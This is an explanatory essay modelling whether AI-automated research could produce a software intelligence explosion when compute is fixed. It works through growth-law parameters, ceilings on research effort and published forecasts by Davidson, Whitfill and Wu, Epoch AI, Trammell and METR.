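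Suppose unlimited AI researchers arrive all at once, so that R jumps to its ceiling, M, and stays there. The growth rate jumps to M^λ times its starting value, but then falls as A rises, provided β is above zero. Solving the growth law gives efficiency after t years:

A = (1 + β·g·M^λ·t)^(1/β)

Because M^λ and t appear only as a product, one year at the ceiling improves software as much as M^λ years of research by today's staff on today's chips. Software never stops improving in this model, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling. The rate drops to today's level when A reaches M^(λ/β) and is lower after that, even with unlimited researchers.

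### An illustrative year at a ceiling of 32

As an illustration, not a forecast, suppose λ = 1, M = 32, and software efficiency is growing at a rate that would triple it in a year, so g = ln 3 ≈ 1.10. If β is 1, efficiency after one year is 1 + 1.10 × 32, or about 36 times its starting value. If β is 0.5, it is (1 + 0.5 × 1.10 × 32)², or about 345 times its starting value.

The table adds a β of 0.3, the low end of the 0.3 to 1 range in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. Kwa describes the parameter values in that piece as basically educated guesses.

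| β | Efficiency after one year at M = 32 | Growth rate after that year, relative to the start | Ceiling needed for a 1,000-fold gain in a year | Ceiling needed for a 100,000-fold gain in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 times | 0.9 | 910 | 91,000 |
| 0.5 | 345 times | 1.7 | 56 | 570 |
| 0.3 | 3,500 times | 2.8 | 21 | 93 |

If β is 1, the acceleration ends in less than eleven months. If β is 0.5, growth stays above its starting rate for about 21 months, by which time software is roughly 1,000 times as efficient.

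Davidson's note for Forethought defines a software intelligence explosion as an increase of at least five orders of magnitude in effective training compute in less than a year, without more hardware. Effective training compute is physical compute multiplied by software efficiency (A), so with the chips fixed, A has to rise 100,000-fold. A ceiling of 32 is too low for any β in the table. With β at 0.5, the ceiling would have to be about 570, which requires a ρ above −0.11 if the compute share s is 0.5. Even if efficiency grew faster at the start, at the fivefold a year METR assumes, the ceiling would have to be about 390.

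The answer changes if a software intelligence explosion only requires about three years of AI progress in one year. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so three years of progress is about a thousandfold gain. A ceiling of 32 allows that gain within a year if β is 0.3, but not if β is 0.5.

These figures also assume that labour is unlimited from the first day. With ρ at −0.2, increasing labour to a thousand times today's level raises research effort only 10.4-fold. If β is 0.5, efficiency then rises about 45-fold over the year instead of 345-fold.

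### Whitfill and Wu's condition

Whitfill and Wu ask a stricter question, which is whether the growth rate of A would keep rising without bound once AI systems could replace human researchers. They write the exponent on A as φ, which equals 1 − β here, and find that the condition depends on the elasticity of substitution:

| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for an explosion | The same condition in terms of β |
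|---|---|---|
| σ below 1 | φ > 1 | β < 0 |
| σ = 1 | φ + (1 − s)·λ > 1 | (1 − s)·λ > β |
| σ above 1 | φ + λ > 1 | λ > β |

When σ is below 1, research effort cannot exceed M, however many AI researchers there are. The growth rate can then keep rising only if A^(−β) keeps rising, which requires β to be negative, meaning that each improvement makes the next one easier to find. But if that were true, today's researchers using today's chips would already produce an explosion without help from AI. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, though not impossible. Chan and colleagues note that in fields such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, steady progress has required more and more research labour.

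The condition does not depend on the size of M. Ceilings of 1.01 and 10^30 both fail it, although the second would allow far faster progress. It is a test for endless acceleration, so a laboratory could fail it and still improve its software 100,000-fold in a year.

The absence of a ceiling does not guarantee an explosion either. In the Cobb-Douglas case (σ = 1) with λ = 1 and β = 0.5, an explosion requires s to be below 0.5. At Ho and Whitfill's central share of 0.67, growth slows even though research effort has no upper limit.

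### When better software raises the ceiling

In Whitfill and Wu's main model, better algorithms increase the number of AI researchers but leave research compute unchanged. If they also make experiments cheaper in the same proportion, as Davidson argues, the limit on research effort is no longer M but M·A. With labour unlimited, the growth law becomes

growth rate of A = g·M^λ·A^(λ − β)

The growth rate now rises with A if λ is greater than β. This is the same condition as when σ is above 1, even though labour and compute are still complements here. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of experiments, which more than makes up for the greater difficulty of finding ideas if λ exceeds β.

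The size of M then matters much less. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, a 100,000-fold gain in one year requires a ceiling of only about 1.8 at the starting efficiency, compared with 570 when the ceiling is fixed. With M = 32, the formula gives the same gain in three weeks and an infinite A almost immediately afterwards.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) treats a prediction of infinitely good software as a sign that something missing from the model, such as an upper limit on software quality (A), must take effect first. It also shows that A cannot reach infinity in finite time unless the time each pass through the feedback loop takes shrinks towards zero. If each new generation of AI takes at least a month to develop, growth can still be faster than exponential, but an explosion cannot happen within three weeks.

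Better software might also reduce the compute needed for experiments by less than it reduces the compute needed to run AI researchers. Suppose the number of useful experiments grows as A^δ. Research effort is then at most M·A^δ, and growth accelerates if δ·λ is greater than β. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, each doubling of efficiency must let the laboratory run more than 1.41 times as many useful experiments for growth to accelerate. δ is 0 in Whitfill and Wu's original model and 1 in Davidson's argument.

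When a reader raised the argument about cheaper experiments, Whitfill and Wu accepted that it holds for raw compute, provided that the same improvements help both experiments and AI researchers. It does not hold for near-frontier experiments, where efficiency gains cancel out, so δ is again zero and an explosion again requires a negative β.

### Does past progress support λ above β?

Estimates of λ/β usually come from the history of software progress. If A has grown at a steady rate, the growth law implies that λ/β equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of research effort. The estimate depends on whether research effort includes the gains from experiments that need less compute.

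As a rough illustration, suppose that efficiency has tripled each year while chips for research grew 3.3-fold and staff 2.3-fold, and that labour and compute contribute equally to research effort. Research effort then grew about 2.8-fold a year, and λ/β is 1.08, just enough for acceleration. If better algorithms also reduced the compute each experiment needed, the effective number of experiments grew 9.9-fold a year, not 3.3-fold. Research effort then grew about 4.8-fold a year, and λ/β is 0.70, too low for acceleration.

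The argument that an explosion remains possible because experiments will need less compute also weakens the evidence that λ exceeds β. Past researchers would have had the same help, as well as more chips every year, and progress still did not accelerate. A more optimistic estimate of tenfold growth in efficiency brings λ/β back to 1.06. The history is therefore compatible with either answer, and anyone who assumes that A raises the ceiling has to estimate β again on the same assumption.

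Chan and colleagues cite Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of λ/β, which lie between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. Only one of the three 90 per cent intervals lies entirely above 1, and another runs from 0.38 to 2.7. Averaging the separate estimates gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Taken literally, a λ above 1 would mean that researchers help one another more than they hinder one another, a possibility that most of these models rule out.

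With these averages and no compute bottleneck, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half. A fixed ceiling of 5.7 on the pace would rule that out. Chan and colleagues also warn that the estimates come from a period when compute was growing rapidly, and that the true value would be lower if compute stopped growing.

### Other ways the ceiling could rise

AI systems that choose experiments better would raise the ceiling without reducing the compute needed for any single experiment. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares the experimental judgement of AI systems with that of human experts, estimates that improvements in this skill have recently doubled the value of a given amount of compute for every 4.6-point rise on a general index of AI capability. In the AI Futures Model, improvements in research taste can sustain an explosion by themselves. Replacing one forecaster's assumption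 of about eight points per doubling with 4.6 raises the share of simulations in which this happens from 51 to 88 per cent. This result assumes that the recent rate of improvement continues and that the parts of research taste not covered by the test improve as quickly.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models a ceiling that is set by the tasks only humans can do and rises as AI takes them over. In this model, an explosion is possible even though people always keep some of the work. AI must take over the remaining tasks fast enough, and software efficiency must improve fast enough to supply labour for the tasks already automated. Each process has a rate of return that must exceed 1. The central estimates are 3.45 for taking over tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, and an explosion occurs in 49 per cent of simulations.

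That percentage leaves out M, because the model does not include compute for experiments, but it still shows why a ceiling at one moment is not enough to settle whether a software intelligence explosion is possible. The estimated return on taking over tasks is high enough that efficiency, not the ceiling, is the weaker condition in 80 per cent of simulations.

### What forecasters conclude, and whether they have changed their minds

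The growth law could explain the claim by Erdil and Barnett of Epoch AI that a software-only singularity would fizzle out before efficiency had improved tenfold. Their elasticity of 0.7 gives a ceiling of 5.0 if s is 0.5. Growth then falls back to its starting rate once A reaches 5.0^(λ/β), which is less than ten if λ/β is below about 1.4. The claim is therefore reasonable for a fixed ceiling of 5.0, but it depends on experiments not needing less compute over time.

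Davidson's note for Forethought, last updated in May 2025, gave a 10 to 40 per cent chance of a software intelligence explosion despite compute bottlenecks, though he called the numbers very tentative. He thought bottlenecks were unlikely to prevent an explosion in its early stages but could well stop it after a few orders of magnitude of progress.

Three months later, Davidson and Tom Houlden published a fuller forecast for Forethought, starting from the same 900-fold increase in labour as Forethought's interviews. They estimated that software progress would initially be 2 to 32 times faster than in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. In one of their methods, a Cobb-Douglas calculation, having 30 times as many researchers raised the pace 2.8-fold, and having each think 30 times faster raised it another 5.5-fold, for a total of 15. They chose a median of 8 rather than 15 partly because earlier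 AI systems would already have found the easiest improvements.

The range of 2 to 32 is a starting speed, not a ceiling. Davidson and Houlden assume σ = 1, so the pace can keep rising until software approaches its limits, which they place 6 to 16 orders of magnitude away. Fixed compute affects their forecast mainly by reducing the return on research effort, which must be above 1 for progress to accelerate. They lowered that return from about 4 to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, and then to 1.7 because researchers could no longer look for algorithms that work only on larger hardware. Finally, they lowered it to 1.2 to account for returns worsening over time.

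They estimated about a 60 per cent chance of at least three years' worth of overall AI progress in one year, and about a 20 per cent chance of at least ten years' worth. Davidson had earlier defined an explosion as five orders of magnitude, which corresponds to about five years of progress, so the two forecasts are compatible.

The assumption that σ = 1 is important because it implies that there is no ceiling. If an eightfold speedup from 900 times the labour instead came from a CES function with share parameter s = 0.5, the ceiling would be about 15. Research that started at the eightfold pace could then speed up by slightly less than a factor of two, unless experiments also came to need less compute. A forecaster could therefore accept the median estimate of 8 and still reject the further acceleration.

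Davidson's later publications are no more sceptical. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy in which AI fully automates software research and 5 per cent of research in other sectors. In the simulation, growth becomes infinite within six years, and bottlenecks do not change this if automation advances fast enough. But the simulation includes progress in other technologies and lets higher output fund more research, so it provides little evidence about what happens when compute is fixed. Davidson also co-wrote the September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues, which describes the evidence on that narrower question as mixed and gives no probability.

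In July 2026, Epoch AI published a more favourable view by a different author, its head of economics, Trammell. He wrote that automating research would probably still produce a technological explosion, but he objects that forecasts of one, especially of its timing, leave out how fast the limit on parallel research rises.

As with M, the outcome depends on how fast the ceiling rises, and Trammell distinguishes three possibilities. If the tools for dividing and combining research improve at least as fast as the supply of researchers grows, the usual forecasts hold. If they improve more slowly, but still faster than technology as a whole, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If they improve only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

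Hardly anyone has studied how fast that happens. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much each group achieves in a fixed time. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how far those tools raise the limit.

The most recent assessment is of Anthropic, whose compute is still growing. According to a summary by Globaia, METR reported on 5 November 2026 that it saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data at the company over the next 12 months, and that the risk of even faster acceleration was significant. METR also said that its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the work and that it might be missing some. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the judgement. Even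 if METR is right, a company that keeps adding chips could go a year without hitting a bottleneck that would stop it if its compute were fixed.
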